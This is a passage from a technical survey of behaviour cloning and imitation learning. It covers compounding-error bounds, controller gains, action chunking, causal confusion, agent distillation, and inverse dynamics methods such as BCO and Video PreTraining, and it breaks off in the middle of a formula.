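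If the system is also stable with the *clone* in control, compounding is not a problem. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the loss is then at most $C(2 + L)/(1-\rho)$ times the clone's total action error on the expert's states, where $L$ bounds how fast the clone's action changes with the state. This factor does not depend on the horizon. But the demonstrations only show how the system behaves under the expert's control, and the clone may react differently as soon as it is slightly off course.

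### The lower bound

Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of tasks that look easy. Every system in it is stable both open-loop and under its expert, and every expert is smooth and deterministic. Some learner can bring its action error on the expert's states down to a constant times $\epsilon_n$, which shrinks as a power of the number of demonstrations $n$. In one version $\epsilon_n = 1/n$. Yet for every learner that produces *simple* policies, there is a task in the family on which its expected loss is at least a constant times

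$$\min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\epsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}.$$

A simple policy has no memory, and its average action changes smoothly with the state, with slope at most $L$ and curvature at most $M$. It may add random noise, but only with the same distribution in every state. Ordinary neural networks that output a single action, or a Gaussian with fixed variance, fit this description if they are smooth enough.

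The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The second term caps the guaranteed loss, and the cap falls as the policies become steeper or more sharply curved. A second theorem shows that, below the cap, losses of this order occur with at least some fixed probability however long the task, so they are not confined to a few very unlucky runs.

### Two systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart

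At the heart of the proof are two systems. In each, the state consists of two numbers, $y$ and $z$, and the action adds $v$ to the first and $w$ to the second. With one setting of the construction's parameter, the next values $y'$ and $z'$ are

$$\text{System 1:}\quad y' = 1.25y + 0.375z + v, \qquad z' = -0.375y + 0.5z + w$$

$$\text{System 2:}\quad y' = -0.9375y + 0.375z + v, \qquad z' = 0.5z + w.$$

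With no action, both systems settle at zero. The demonstrations start with $y = 0$, and both experts set $v = -0.375z$ and $w = 0$. This keeps $y$ at zero while $z$ halves at each step, so the recordings from the two systems are identical. The experts differ only when $y$ is not zero, which never happens in the demonstrations. In that case, the first expert adds $-1.25y$ to $v$ and the second adds $0.9375y$, and each brings its system's $y$ back to zero in one step.

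Near zero, a smooth clone that copies the demonstrated actions behaves like $v = \kappa y - 0.375z$, for some number $\kappa$ that the data do not determine. Each step then multiplies $y$ by $1.25 + \kappa$ in system 1 and by $\kappa - 0.9375$ in system 2. These two factors differ by 2.1875, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1. Even the value that minimises the larger of the two growth rates, $\kappa \approx -0.16$, makes the deviation grow by about 9% per step in both systems.

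Copying a good expert destabilises system 1, which is stable when left alone. Without the influence of $z$, $y$ would grow by 25% per step, but a positive $y$ lowers $z$, which then reduces $y$. The expert's demonstrated action cancels the effect of $z$ on $y$, so a clone that copies it lets $y$ grow. The expert prevents this growth by also reacting to $y$ directly.

The system can only amplify an error that already exists. Half of the demonstrations therefore start in a different region, where the expert's action is a complicated function of the state and takes the system exactly to zero in one step. The clone can only approximate that function, so after this step $y$ is off by roughly $\epsilon_n$. The clone could avoid the later growth by doing nothing near zero, but then it would fail to imitate the expert in the demonstrated states, which the cost function also penalises.

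### What the proof relies on

This result requires that the learner not know the dynamics and be unable to practise. If it knew the dynamics, it could consider only policies that make the system stable, although searching for one might take an impractical amount of computation. With practice, it could identify the system in the two-system example by taking a single step from a state with $y \neq 0$.

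The restriction to simple policies matters too, as a one-dimensional example from the same paper shows. Let $y' = \pm 1.1y + v$, with the sign fixed but unknown. A smooth policy without memory fails for one sign or the other. A policy that alternates between $v = 1.1y$ and $v = -1.1y$ succeeds for both, because one of the two actions sets $y$ to zero, where it stays. A policy with memory can work out the sign from the first step. Choosing between the two actions at random with equal probability also works most of the time, because the chance that $y$ is still nonzero halves with every step, although in those rare cases $|y|$ has grown by a factor of 2.2 per step. These policies work for this particular construction, but nobody has shown that they prevent exponential growth in stable systems generally.

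The bound applies to any simple policy learned from the same data, whatever algorithm produced it. It therefore covers offline inverse reinforcement learning, which computes a policy for its inferred reward function without practising in the environment. Knowing the true cost function would not help the learner either, because all the tasks in the family share the same cost, so it does not help identify which system the learner faces. The bound does not cover inverse reinforcement learning with practice in the environment.

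If the systems may be unstable without the expert, Simchowitz and colleagues can drop the restriction on policies. They prove a lower bound proportional to $2^H\epsilon_n$, capped at a constant, for any policy, including those with memory and elaborate randomness. An error can therefore grow about a thousandfold in ten steps. The proof needs a state with many dimensions, at least 43 for a task of 100 steps, because in one dimension a policy with memory could still learn the sign in time.

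### Why widely spread demonstrations remove the problem

The demonstrations in the two-system example lie exactly on the line $y = 0$. If they had included states a little to either side, they would have shown how the expert reacts to $y$, and the clone would not have had to guess $\kappa$. Simchowitz and colleagues turn this into a positive result for plain behaviour cloning. It requires the expert's states to have a probability density that changes only gradually from place to place, except in a region the expert seldom visits. The clone and expert must also be smooth, and the system must be stable under the expert, though it need not be stable on its own. If the clone's action error $E$ on the expert's states is small enough, its loss is at most a constant times

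$$H\,\frac{C^2}{(1-\rho)^2}\left(E + \sqrt{\eta}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the probability of being in or close to the seldom-visited region. The growth with the horizon is linear.

The proof uses a tube of radius $r$ around the expert's path. If the clone's action differs from the expert's by at most $(1-\rho)r/C$ everywhere in the tube, the clone never leaves it. With $C = 1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $r = 0.1$, the permitted difference is 0.01. While the clone is inside the tube, each of its errors is at most 0.01, and the expert's stabilising reactions, which the clone closely copies, keep the combined effect of these errors below 0.1. Spread-out data are needed because a low average error on the expert's exact path is little evidence of accuracy in the rest of the tube. When the density of the data changes gradually, states slightly off the path are nearly as common in the data as states on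 it, so a smooth clone with a low average error is usually accurate around the path as well.

A deterministic expert does not explore, so the spread has to come from varied starting states or deliberate disturbances. Pomerleau's shifted road images served the same purpose. Simchowitz and colleagues expect their result to extend to DART, which injects noise during demonstrations, but leave the details to later work. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites the lower bound as a reason to change how experts collect data and how robots execute actions, rather than the training procedure.

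### A simulation of the difficult case

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on a four-dimensional version of their construction. They trained each kind of policy five times on 8,192 demonstrations and tested every network from 16 starting states on runs of up to 32 steps. The score was the largest deviation in the direction the demonstrations leave unexplored.

For ordinary cloning, this deviation increased during training even as the validation loss, the error on held-out demonstrations, went down. Random actions produced larger deviations than any of the trained policies at first but smaller ones in the end, because the system damps noise. The score ignored errors in other directions, so this result does not mean that random actions imitate well. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better than ordinary cloning,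 and executing several predicted actions in a row helped further. Because the system was designed to be difficult, the experiment confirms that the effect can occur with trained networks but does not show how common it is in real robots.

### Controller gains and what validation loss misses

In many robot arms, the policy does not drive the motors directly. It outputs a target position for each joint, and a controller converts the target into a torque, roughly

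$$\text{torque} = K_p(\text{target} - \text{position}) - K_d \times \text{velocity}.$$

The *gains* $K_p$ and $K_d$ are controller settings. The stiffness $K_p$ pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the damping $K_d$ resists movement.

In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) studied how these settings affect cloning. To keep the demonstrated movements nearly identical, they recorded torques and calculated which position targets would have produced them under each pair of gains. Policies for controllers with low stiffness and high damping had a higher validation loss but succeeded more often on all six simulated tasks. They succeeded 85.1% of the time in block stacking, compared with 39.0% for the other settings, but only 12.7% of the time in unloading a dish rack, compared with 6.9%. Low stiffness and high damping also did best on a real arm, where the researchers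 collected 100 new demonstrations for each of four controllers.

A stiff controller pulls hard towards a wrong target. If the action errors are independent from one moment to the next, with intensity $\sigma^2$, they add energy to a joint of mass $m$ at an average rate of $K_p^2\sigma^2/2m$. Damping removes energy at a rate of $K_d$ times the mean squared velocity. When the two rates balance, the joint's position error has variance

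$$\frac{\sigma^2 K_p}{2K_d}.$$

Halving the stiffness or doubling the damping therefore halves the variance, provided the policy's action errors stay the same size.

Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, builds on this to bound the probability that a joint strays more than a distance $r$ from the expert's path within $H$ steps. For a single joint, the bound is

$$2(H+1)\exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\,\Gamma\,\ell}\right).$$

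$\ell$ is the validation loss plus an allowance for larger errors when the policy is run. The amplification $\Gamma$ is the sum of the squared displacements that one unit of action error causes over the following steps. A policy with a lower loss can therefore have a worse bound if its controller amplifies errors more.

Seo first tested this on one simulated joint, giving all four controllers random action errors of the same size. The second test used neural networks trained to pick up and place a can in a robot simulator. The two experiments used different gains. In both, a failure means straying too far from the expert's path, whether or not the robot completes the task.

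| Controller | One joint: failures | Can task: validation loss | Can task: failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stiffness, high damping | 1% | 0.679 | 0% |
| High stiffness, high damping | 26% | 0.382 | 1.3% |
| Low stiffness, low damping | 22% | 0.714 | 21.3% |
| High stiffness, low damping | 75% | 0.270 | 89.3% |

In the can task, the controller with the lowest validation loss had by far the most failures. The networks had to predict different position targets under each controller, so their losses are not directly comparable. Seo recommends comparing the product of loss and amplification instead. Without a good model of the robot, engineers can estimate the amplification by briefly disturbing the policy's actions and measuring how far the arm strays, but this requires running the policy. The can results come from only three training runs per controller, and Seo treats the product as a way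 to rank controllers, not to predict failure rates.

Two policies that use the same controller have the same $\Gamma$, so Seo's bound is lower for the one with the lower loss. However, the analysis treats the clone's errors as independent noise. It leaves out wrong reactions by the clone to its own deviations, which cause the exponential growth in Simchowitz and colleagues' construction. In their simulation, a lower validation loss went with larger deviations even though the system stayed the same. Validation loss can be used to detect that a policy has failed to learn the demonstrated actions, but not to establish that it is safe to run.

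The choice of controller also matters when the demonstrations contain no actions. Bronars and colleagues point out that systems trained on human video typically use the next recorded position as the action label, which assumes that the robot reaches each target perfectly. But a controller with low stiffness and high damping, the settings that worked best for cloning, lags behind its targets, so these labels do not suit it.

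## What experiments show about why cloned policies fail

A robot's cloned policy can fail for reasons other than compounding error. The demonstrator may have relied on memory that the policy lacks, or the policy may have learned to rely on a cue that stops working once the policy is in control. Recent experiments try to separate these causes by changing one at a time. Most of them study a common practice in robotics, in which the policy acts for up to a second without a new observation.

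### Action chunking and noise injection

*Action chunking* means predicting the next $k$ actions from one observation and executing some or all of them before using a new observation. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, point out that this makes a robot slower to react, and that the best robots trained by reinforcement learning replan as often as they can. Yet cloned policies that replan at every step usually do worse than those that execute several actions in a row.

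*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* gives a theory in which chunking limits compounding error. The system must be open-loop stable, so that deviations die away under a fixed list of actions. The chunks must also be ones that some policy would produce in some stable model of the system, even if that model is wrong. If the chunks are long enough, the clone's squared deviation from the expert, summed over the task, is at most its squared prediction error on the expert's runs times a constant that does not depend on the horizon. The exponential lower bound for smooth policies without memory does not apply, because within a chunk the policy acts on an earlier state.

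A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Let $y$ be the deviation from the expert's path, and suppose it shrinks by 10% per step if left alone. The demonstrations contain no reactions to deviations, and the clone wrongly adds $0.3y$ at each step. Each step then multiplies $y$ by 1.2, which makes it 38 times as large after 20 steps. Suppose instead that the clone plans all 20 actions at the start, as one chunk, using a faulty model in which the deviation shrinks by 20% per step. It adds 0.3, 0.24, 0.192 and so on times the initial deviation. These actions are still wrong, but they shrink over time regardless of the actual deviation, which ends at 45% of its initial size. A chunk of five actions would be too short, because it would leave the deviation 38% larger. In this example, a chunk needs at least 11 actions to shrink the deviation.

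Predicting a long chunk and executing only its first action gives no such protection. Chunking can also do harm if the system is not open-loop stable, as it did on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Robot arms are often open-loop stable because a low-level controller pulls them towards each commanded position.

*Noise injection* does not require open-loop stability, but the system must be stable under the expert's control, and the dynamics and policies must be smooth. In some of the demonstrations, the researchers add a small random disturbance to each action before the robot executes it, but record the action the expert intended. The recordings then show how the expert acts when the robot is slightly off course. The disturbances enter the system in the same way as the clone's errors, so they push the system furthest in the directions where those errors would grow fastest.

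When noise is added to half the demonstrations, the bound on the summed squared deviation is proportional to $H/\sigma^2$ times the prediction error, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. The other half must be noise-free because noise can shift the average path of a nonlinear system. On HalfCheetah, noise injection worked about as well as DAgger and DART, which collect data over several rounds. Policies trained on the noisy actions instead of the intended ones failed badly.

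The same researchers tested chunking on Tool Hang, a simulated task in which a robot arm assembles a stand and hangs a tool on it. Their expert was a trained deterministic policy, and the learner received the full state. With 100 demonstrations, executing slightly more actions per chunk greatly increased the success rate, while the number of actions predicted had little lasting effect. The expert had no memory, so human habits such as pausing cannot explain the gain.

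### Policies that act on old observations

Human demonstrators' actions depend partly on the past. Such an expert is called *non-Markovian*, while a *Markovian* expert's action depends only on the current state. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memory in Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Their networks predicted a person's action best from the camera images of ten steps earlier. If people had acted only on the current images, older images could not have contained more information about the action.

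In one task, people reached a drawer handle, paused, and then pulled. The images hardly change during the pause, so a policy that receives only the current images cannot determine how long the pause has lasted.

Lazzati and colleagues then built *delayed* policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one and does not fix a sequence of actions in advance. If chunking worked by reducing the number of decisions or by keeping a sequence consistent, delayed policies should do worse than chunked ones. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the best chunk length and delay for each row.

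| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunked | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, a fixed delay did better than chunking. Memory explains only part of this, because the tasks where people relied most on the past were not generally those where chunking helped most. Lazzati and colleagues attribute another part to compounding error. An observation from ten steps ago contains less accumulated error than the current one, so it is more like the training data.

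Their theory supports this for deterministic systems in which a difference between two states or actions never produces a larger one at the next step. A policy that uses the current state can lose an amount proportional to $2^H\epsilon$ in the worst case. With a chunk or a delay of $k$ steps, the loss has the same bound, proportional to $(k+1)^{H/k}\epsilon$. For $H = 100$ and $k = 10$, the factor falls from about $10^{30}$ to $3 \times 10^{10}$, though neither number is a realistic forecast. The smaller bound holds only if the policy accurately predicts the expert's later actions from the earlier state.

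A fixed delay did not match chunking on the last four tasks, which come from the Robomimic benchmark. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that a chunked policy also works as an *ensemble*, a group of predictors that make different mistakes. During training, it learns to predict the same action from the current observation, from the one before, and so on. A fixed delay uses only one of these predictions. When the researchers picked a random delay at each step, the results came close to those of chunking. On a real robot arm, with three tasks and 50 trials per result, random delays matched or exceeded chunking.

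The ensemble explanation of chunking's success is less well supported than the finding about delays. Ensembles usually help by averaging, and averaging the predictions reduced the error on held-out demonstrations. On Tool Hang, however, the averaged policy succeeded only 42.2% of the time, well below both chunking and random delays. Ensembles of separately trained networks raised the success rate to 87.6% on Tool Hang and from 12.6% to 41.5% on Transport. They are therefore a promising remedy, but a larger ensemble could help even if chunking works for a different reason.

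The results also depend on how often the robot acts. Lazzati and colleagues ran their main experiments at 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies no longer matched chunking, perhaps because people change their minds much less often than that and several successive actions are part of the same decision.

### Changing the expert's memory

A delay helps with both memory and compounding error, so it cannot fully separate their effects. Zeng and colleagues changed the expert instead. In their main task, a simulated robot picks up a table leg, inserts it into a table top and screws it in. They programmed an expert that chose its actions from the current and previous states. Their policies received two frames of history, so the expert was Markovian given those inputs. They then made a version with human-like habits, which followed a hidden plan, waited up to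 16 steps before moving to the next stage, and repeated its alignment movements a hidden number of times.

Zeng and colleagues trained policies on 200 demonstrations from each program and from a person. Every policy predicted 15 actions, and the researchers varied how many it executed before replanning. Policies trained on the Markovian program's demonstrations did best when they executed one action at a time. For policies trained on demonstrations from the person or the modified program, success rose and then fell as they executed more actions before replanning. Comparisons between Markovian and human experts on three other simulated tasks showed the same pattern.

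Policies that replanned often would line up the table leg again and again without inserting it, possibly because they could not tell how long they had been waiting. For example, if an expert always waits nine steps and moves on the tenth, a policy that cannot tell these steps apart may learn to move with probability 0.1 at each one. It then has a 12% chance of still waiting after 20 steps. If it always picks the most common action, it never moves. A policy that predicts a chunk of actions at once can reproduce the whole pause if the chunk starts just before it.

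To test compounding error, Zeng and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 100 to 1,000. With only 100 demonstrations from the Markovian program, executing four actions at a time worked best. From 200 upwards, adding demonstrations shifted the results only slightly in favour of executing fewer actions at a time.

They also tried HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which a person marks where a failed run went wrong and the expert takes over from there. Three rounds of 40 corrections each had little effect on the best number of actions to execute. The corrections reduced missed insertions, but policies trained on the non-Markovian expert still got stuck aligning endlessly. That expert's corrections depended on the past just as its original demonstrations had, so the policy did not learn from them when to stop.

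In this setting, then, the expert's memory affected the best execution length much more than compounding error did. But the data experiment and HG-DAgger covered only the table-leg task, and the best execution length does not directly measure how many failures each cause produces. The robot could still suffer compounding errors that chunking does not prevent.

### Why the Tool Hang result disagrees

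Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their results conflict with those in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. Both groups used Markovian experts, but longer execution helped on Tool Hang and not in Zeng and colleagues' main comparisons. One possible explanation they offer is that Tool Hang had relatively few demonstrations, which would make compounding error worse. Another is that its expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and discarding its failures might have made the remaining demonstrations non-Markovian.

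The shortage of data is the more convincing explanation, because Zeng and colleagues saw a similar preference for longer execution when they used 100 demonstrations. The filtering explanation is doubtful for a deterministic expert that uses only the current state, because discarding some runs does not change which action the expert takes in a given state. Repeating the Tool Hang experiment with several hundred demonstrations would be a direct test.

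Differences in data may also explain why Lazzati and colleagues give compounding error a larger role, since they had 50 demonstrations per Libero task. Together, the studies suggest that compounding error is an important reason for chunking when data are scarce, and that the expert's memory matters more once there are a few hundred demonstrations. Nobody has yet varied both across a wide range of tasks.

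### Longer histories and causal confusion

Zeng and colleagues gave the policy a longer history, the obvious remedy if missing memory is the problem, on the table-leg task with 200 human demonstrations. Executing six actions at a time worked best with 2 frames of history, but executing one or two worked best with 16 or 20 frames. With 1,000 demonstrations from the non-Markovian program, the best long-history policy succeeded 93.2% of the time and the best two-frame policy 90.6%, a small difference for 500 test runs per setting.

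The same pattern appeared on a real robot that had to shake exactly one pill out of a bottle. With a history of 2 frames, the robot succeeded in 50% of trials when it executed two actions at a time and in 75% when it executed eight. With 8 frames, the figures were 90% and 60%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the difference between the two best settings (90% and 75%) could be due to chance. A history of 12 frames did worse than 8 at short execution lengths, probably because longer inputs need more data.

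A longer history can also mislead the policy. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named this problem *causal confusion* in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their example, a dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A clone can predict braking very well from the light without learning to look for pedestrians. When the clone drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so it may never brake. Hiding the dashboard would make the clone drive better, even though it would have less information.

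Past frames can mislead a policy in the same way as the indicator. They show what the expert was just doing, and because people usually continue the same movement, a policy can predict well by repeating the last action. More demonstrations of the same kind may not correct this, because the misleading cue predicts the expert's actions in those too. De Haan and colleagues trained policies that relied on different subsets of the inputs, then chose among them using trial runs or by querying the expert.

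This danger is one reason many robot policies use only one or two frames. In one version of a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, success fell sharply as the history grew, and Zeng and colleagues suspect causal confusion. Their other tasks showed no comparable decline, so the problem may depend on how well the network can tell situations apart.

### Remedies that keep the action labels

Zeng and colleagues also tested noise injection with their non-Markovian program. Moderate noise raised success at some execution lengths, while badly chosen settings lowered it. Noise did not clearly shift the best execution length, but the test was confounded by two other effects. The later labels in a chunk came from states that the disturbances had helped to produce, rather than the states the robot would have reached by executing the earlier labels. The noise could also push the robot back across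 a boundary between stages after the program had moved on, which made the right action more ambiguous.

Another approach, *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* (Zhang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), changes how the network learns from the existing demonstrations, because a policy's errors matter more in some directions than in others. Suppose the expert's states vary with variance 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in another. On the demonstrations, a policy with an error of 0.1 in the first direction has a squared loss of 0.01, while a policy with an error of 1 in the second has a loss of only 0.0001. But if the second policy's error makes the system drift until the variance in that direction is also 1, its loss in use rises to 1.

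Ordinary gradient descent learns slowly in directions where the data vary little. DoPr rescales each layer's update according to how that layer's inputs vary, so that the network learns more evenly across directions, and then passes the result to a standard optimiser such as Adam. Zhang and colleagues report better performance in continuous control, robotics and language generation without changing the data or the training objective. Validation loss did not consistently improve when performance did, which fits their argument that validation loss measures the wrong thing.

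A policy's performance can even depend on when training stops. Zeng and colleagues found that policies that frequently replanned tended to do better when taken from earlier in training. On the pill task, using the last saved network instead of an earlier one lowered the success rate by up to 40%. Developers can find such differences only by running the policies.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent also acts in steps, writing a command, reading the output and deciding what to do next. Developers often train a smaller *student* model on transcripts from a stronger *teacher*, which is behaviour cloning. The student usually sees the whole transcript, so it has more of the past than a robot with two camera frames, although the teacher's private reasoning may be missing. Distribution shift remains a problem. If the student edits the wrong file, it has to continue from a transcript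 that the teacher might never have produced.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. The student began a software repair task and the teacher took over partway through, so the training data showed how the teacher continued from states the student had reached. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, this gave a relative improvement over ordinary imitation of 14% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 32 billion.

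## Reconstructing the missing actions from state changes

When a recording shows states but no actions, one option is to infer the actions and then clone as usual. If a car drifts towards the left edge of its lane, its driver probably steered left. A learner that has tried out its own steering can make this inference for every pair of successive states in the expert's recording, using an *inverse dynamics model*. This model takes the two states and gives a probability for each action that could have led from the first to the second.

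### Behavioural cloning from observation

Torabi and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2018 and called it behavioural cloning from observation, or BCO. It has four steps:

1. The learner acts at random for a fixed number of steps and records each state, its own action and the next state.
2. It fits an inverse dynamics model to these records.
3. For each pair of successive states in the expert's demonstrations, it takes the action that the model considers most probable.
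4. It clones the expert from the demonstrations, using the inferred actions as labels.

The second step chooses the inverse model $p_\theta$ that makes the learner's own recorded actions most probable:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{practice}} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid s_i, s_{i+1}).$$

The inverse model receives only the part of the state that describes the learner's own body. For a robot arm reaching for a target, this part includes the joints but not the target's position, so the same model can be used for other targets.

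In the iterated version, BCO($\alpha$), the learner runs its new policy for $\alpha$ times as many steps as in the first round of practice. It adds the new records to the old ones, refits the inverse model, relabels the demonstrations and clones again, repeating this until the policy stops improving. With $\alpha = 0$, the learner practises only before it receives the demonstrations.

Torabi and colleagues tested BCO on four simulated tasks, using programs trained by reinforcement learning as the experts. They compared it with methods that were given the expert's actions, including generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until its behaviour is hard to tell from the expert's.

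| Task | Practice steps before the demonstration | Result of BCO(0) |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 1,000 | equal to the expert |
| MountainCar (driving up a hill) | 2,000 | worse than the other methods |
| Reacher (moving an arm to a target) | 5,000 | better than GAIL when demonstrations were few |
| Ant (running on four legs) | 500,000 | almost as good as GAIL |

The methods that learned by trial needed at least 40 times as many practice steps to match BCO(0). The iterated version performed better than BCO(0) but needed many more steps. On Ant with ten demonstrations, it used an average of 940,000 additional steps with $\alpha = 0.002$ and 5 million with $\alpha = 0.01$.

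BCO has done less well in newer tests. In *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment*, Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues (2026) ran BCO from 10,000 new starting points on each of five simulated tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, BCO scored 0.98 on a swimming task but only 0.41 on Ant and 0.32 on Hopper, a one-legged jumper. They used BCO as a baseline for their own method and ran a later version of the simulator, so the figures do not directly contradict the 2018 results.

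### Actions with the same effect

An inverse model can identify an action only if other actions would have had different results. Suppose a robot holds a tile against a wall while the glue sets. Pushing with 10 newtons or with 20 leaves the tile in the same place, so a record of positions does not show how hard the expert pushed. The model still has to produce a label, and Bayes' rule shows where that label comes from:

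$$P(a \mid s, s') = \frac{P(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b P(s' \mid s, b)\,\pi(b \mid s)}.$$

$\pi$ is the policy that gathered the practice data, and it is random in BCO's first round. If two actions are equally likely to lead to $s'$, their relative probabilities under the model depend only on how often the learner chose each one. If the learner tried both forces equally often, the model gives each of them half the probability, even if the expert always pushed with 20 newtons.

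Actions with partly overlapping effects also distort the labels. Suppose steering left moves the car to the left 80% of the time, and driving straight does so 20% of the time because of a crosswind. After random practice with both actions, the most probable label is "left" for every leftward move and "straight" for every other step. An expert who always steers left will then receive the label "straight" on a fifth of her steps. More random practice cannot correct this, because the model already fits the data from random practice. Making the practice policy, $\pi$ in the formula, more like the expert's can reduce the error.

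A tie between two actions is harmless if they have the same effect on everything that matters, since the clone can use either. But two actions may look tied only because the recording leaves out something important, such as the force on the tile. The model may also average the candidates. For example, turning a dial half a turn clockwise or anticlockwise brings it to the same position, but averaging the two turns leaves the dial where it started. BCO can make this error with continuous actions because its model fits a single bell curve to them.

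Gavenski and colleagues say the usual assumption is that no two combinations of state and action lead to the same next state, and that this rarely holds in practice. An inverse model requires slightly less, since it also receives the starting state. Their alternative, UfO, has no labelling step. It trains a *forward* model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action, on the learner's own practice. It then adjusts the policy until the forward model predicts the expert's next state, so any action with the right effect counts as correct. After a short refinement stage, UfO scored between 1.00 and 1.05 on the five tasks. However, it needs practice after the demonstration, and on HalfCheetah it fell short of the expert with 10 demonstrations and surpassed it only with 300.

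### States that random practice never reaches

The inverse model is least reliable where the learner has practised least, and a random policy rarely reaches the situations an expert demonstrates. Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building, is an extreme example. According to Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, a player facing a tree must attack it for 60 consecutive steps to get one log. A policy that attacks at random half the time would manage this about once in $10^{18}$ attempts, so its practice data would contain nothing about wood or the tools players make from it. The same problem may explain BCO's weak result on MountainCar, where random pushes mostly leave the car in the valley.

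Repeating the cycle helps only if each new policy gets further than the last. When the inverse model labels part of the demonstrations badly, the clone is less likely to perform that part, but Baker and colleagues point out that it has to perform it, or something like it, before the labels can improve.

Radosavovic, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *State-Only Imitation Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, faced this difficulty with a simulated five-fingered hand that has 24 degrees of freedom, too many to explore at random. They trained the policy on both the task's reward and the inferred actions, so that it could improve even while those actions were inaccurate, and they reduced the weight of imitation over time. With 25 demonstrations per task, the policy did about as well as one trained on the true actions and much better than reinforcement learning alone. On a hammering task, policies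 were better when the inverse model had lower error. The inferred actions are those that produce the movement with the learner's hand, and they still helped when the demonstrations came from a hand with different dynamics or a different shape. In those cases, using the demonstrator's real actions made performance worse.

Another solution is to begin with a policy that can already do something similar. In *RIDM*, Pavse, Torabi and colleagues (2019) pre-train their inverse model only when such a policy is available, for instance a slow walk for a robot learning to walk fast. At each step, the inverse model chooses an action from the learner's current state and the expert's next state. The researchers tune this model to earn more reward instead of cloning the expert. A single demonstration is enough, but the method needs a reward function, or at least a measure of distance from the expert's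 path.

### A clone with noisier labels

BCO trains its policy by behaviour cloning, so even with perfect labels, the policy's errors can compound as the task gets longer. If the policy disagrees with its labels on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the expert's steps, and a fraction $\delta$ of the labels are wrong, it can disagree with a deterministic expert on up to $\epsilon + \delta$ of those steps. More video of the same kind reduces $\epsilon$ but does not change $\delta$.

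Wrong labels do less harm if they are scattered, because the right action is still the most common label in most situations, and a clone trained on enough video will learn it. But if the model always mislabels one action as another in the same situation, the clone will learn the wrong action there.

### Video PreTraining

In 2022, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method on a far larger scale. They replaced random practice with recordings of hired players' ordinary Minecraft games, including their key presses and mouse movements. The players reached most of the relevant situations, so the inverse model needed no further rounds of practice. The model could also infer each action from frames before and after it, whereas a policy has to act before the later frames exist.

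The best inverse model learned from 1,962 hours of labelled play. On held-out recordings, it predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movements. Baker and colleagues then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web and filtered out footage with overlays or from other game modes. They used the inverse model to label the remaining 70,000 hours or so, then trained a network with half a billion parameters on the labelled video by behaviour cloning.

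This clone chopped down trees, made planks and sometimes built a crafting table, which takes a proficient player about 970 consecutive actions. It averaged 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the hired players. Further cloning on recordings of people building a simple house raised the number of tables 213-fold and led the model to make stone tools.

Reinforcement learning then improved the cloned model, using a reward for progress towards a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. Training ran for about 1.3 million episodes. A network that started from random weights earned almost nothing. One that had first cloned the web video, and then video of early play in particular, made the pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes, compared with 12% for human players with the same goal. It made the easier iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, compared with 57% for people. These later gains came from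 practice with a reward, and the cloned behaviour made that practice productive by bringing the agent to places where it could earn rewards.

Far fewer labels might have been enough. Baker and colleagues trained inverse models on different amounts of labelled play, then used each model to label the same set of videos for behaviour cloning. The clones crafted nothing unless the inverse model had been trained on at least 10 hours of labelled play, and they improved little or not at all beyond 100 hours.

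### Why inverse models need fewer labels

Anyone with 1,962 hours of labelled play could also clone it directly. Baker and colleagues found the inverse model about a hundred times more data-efficient than a clone of the same recordings. Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, offer an explanation. They assume that the labelled steps come from the expert, as they do approximately in Minecraft but not in BCO. With unlimited unlabelled video and a flexible enough policy $\hat\pi$, they prove that

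$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h^* \,\|\, \hat h\big),$$

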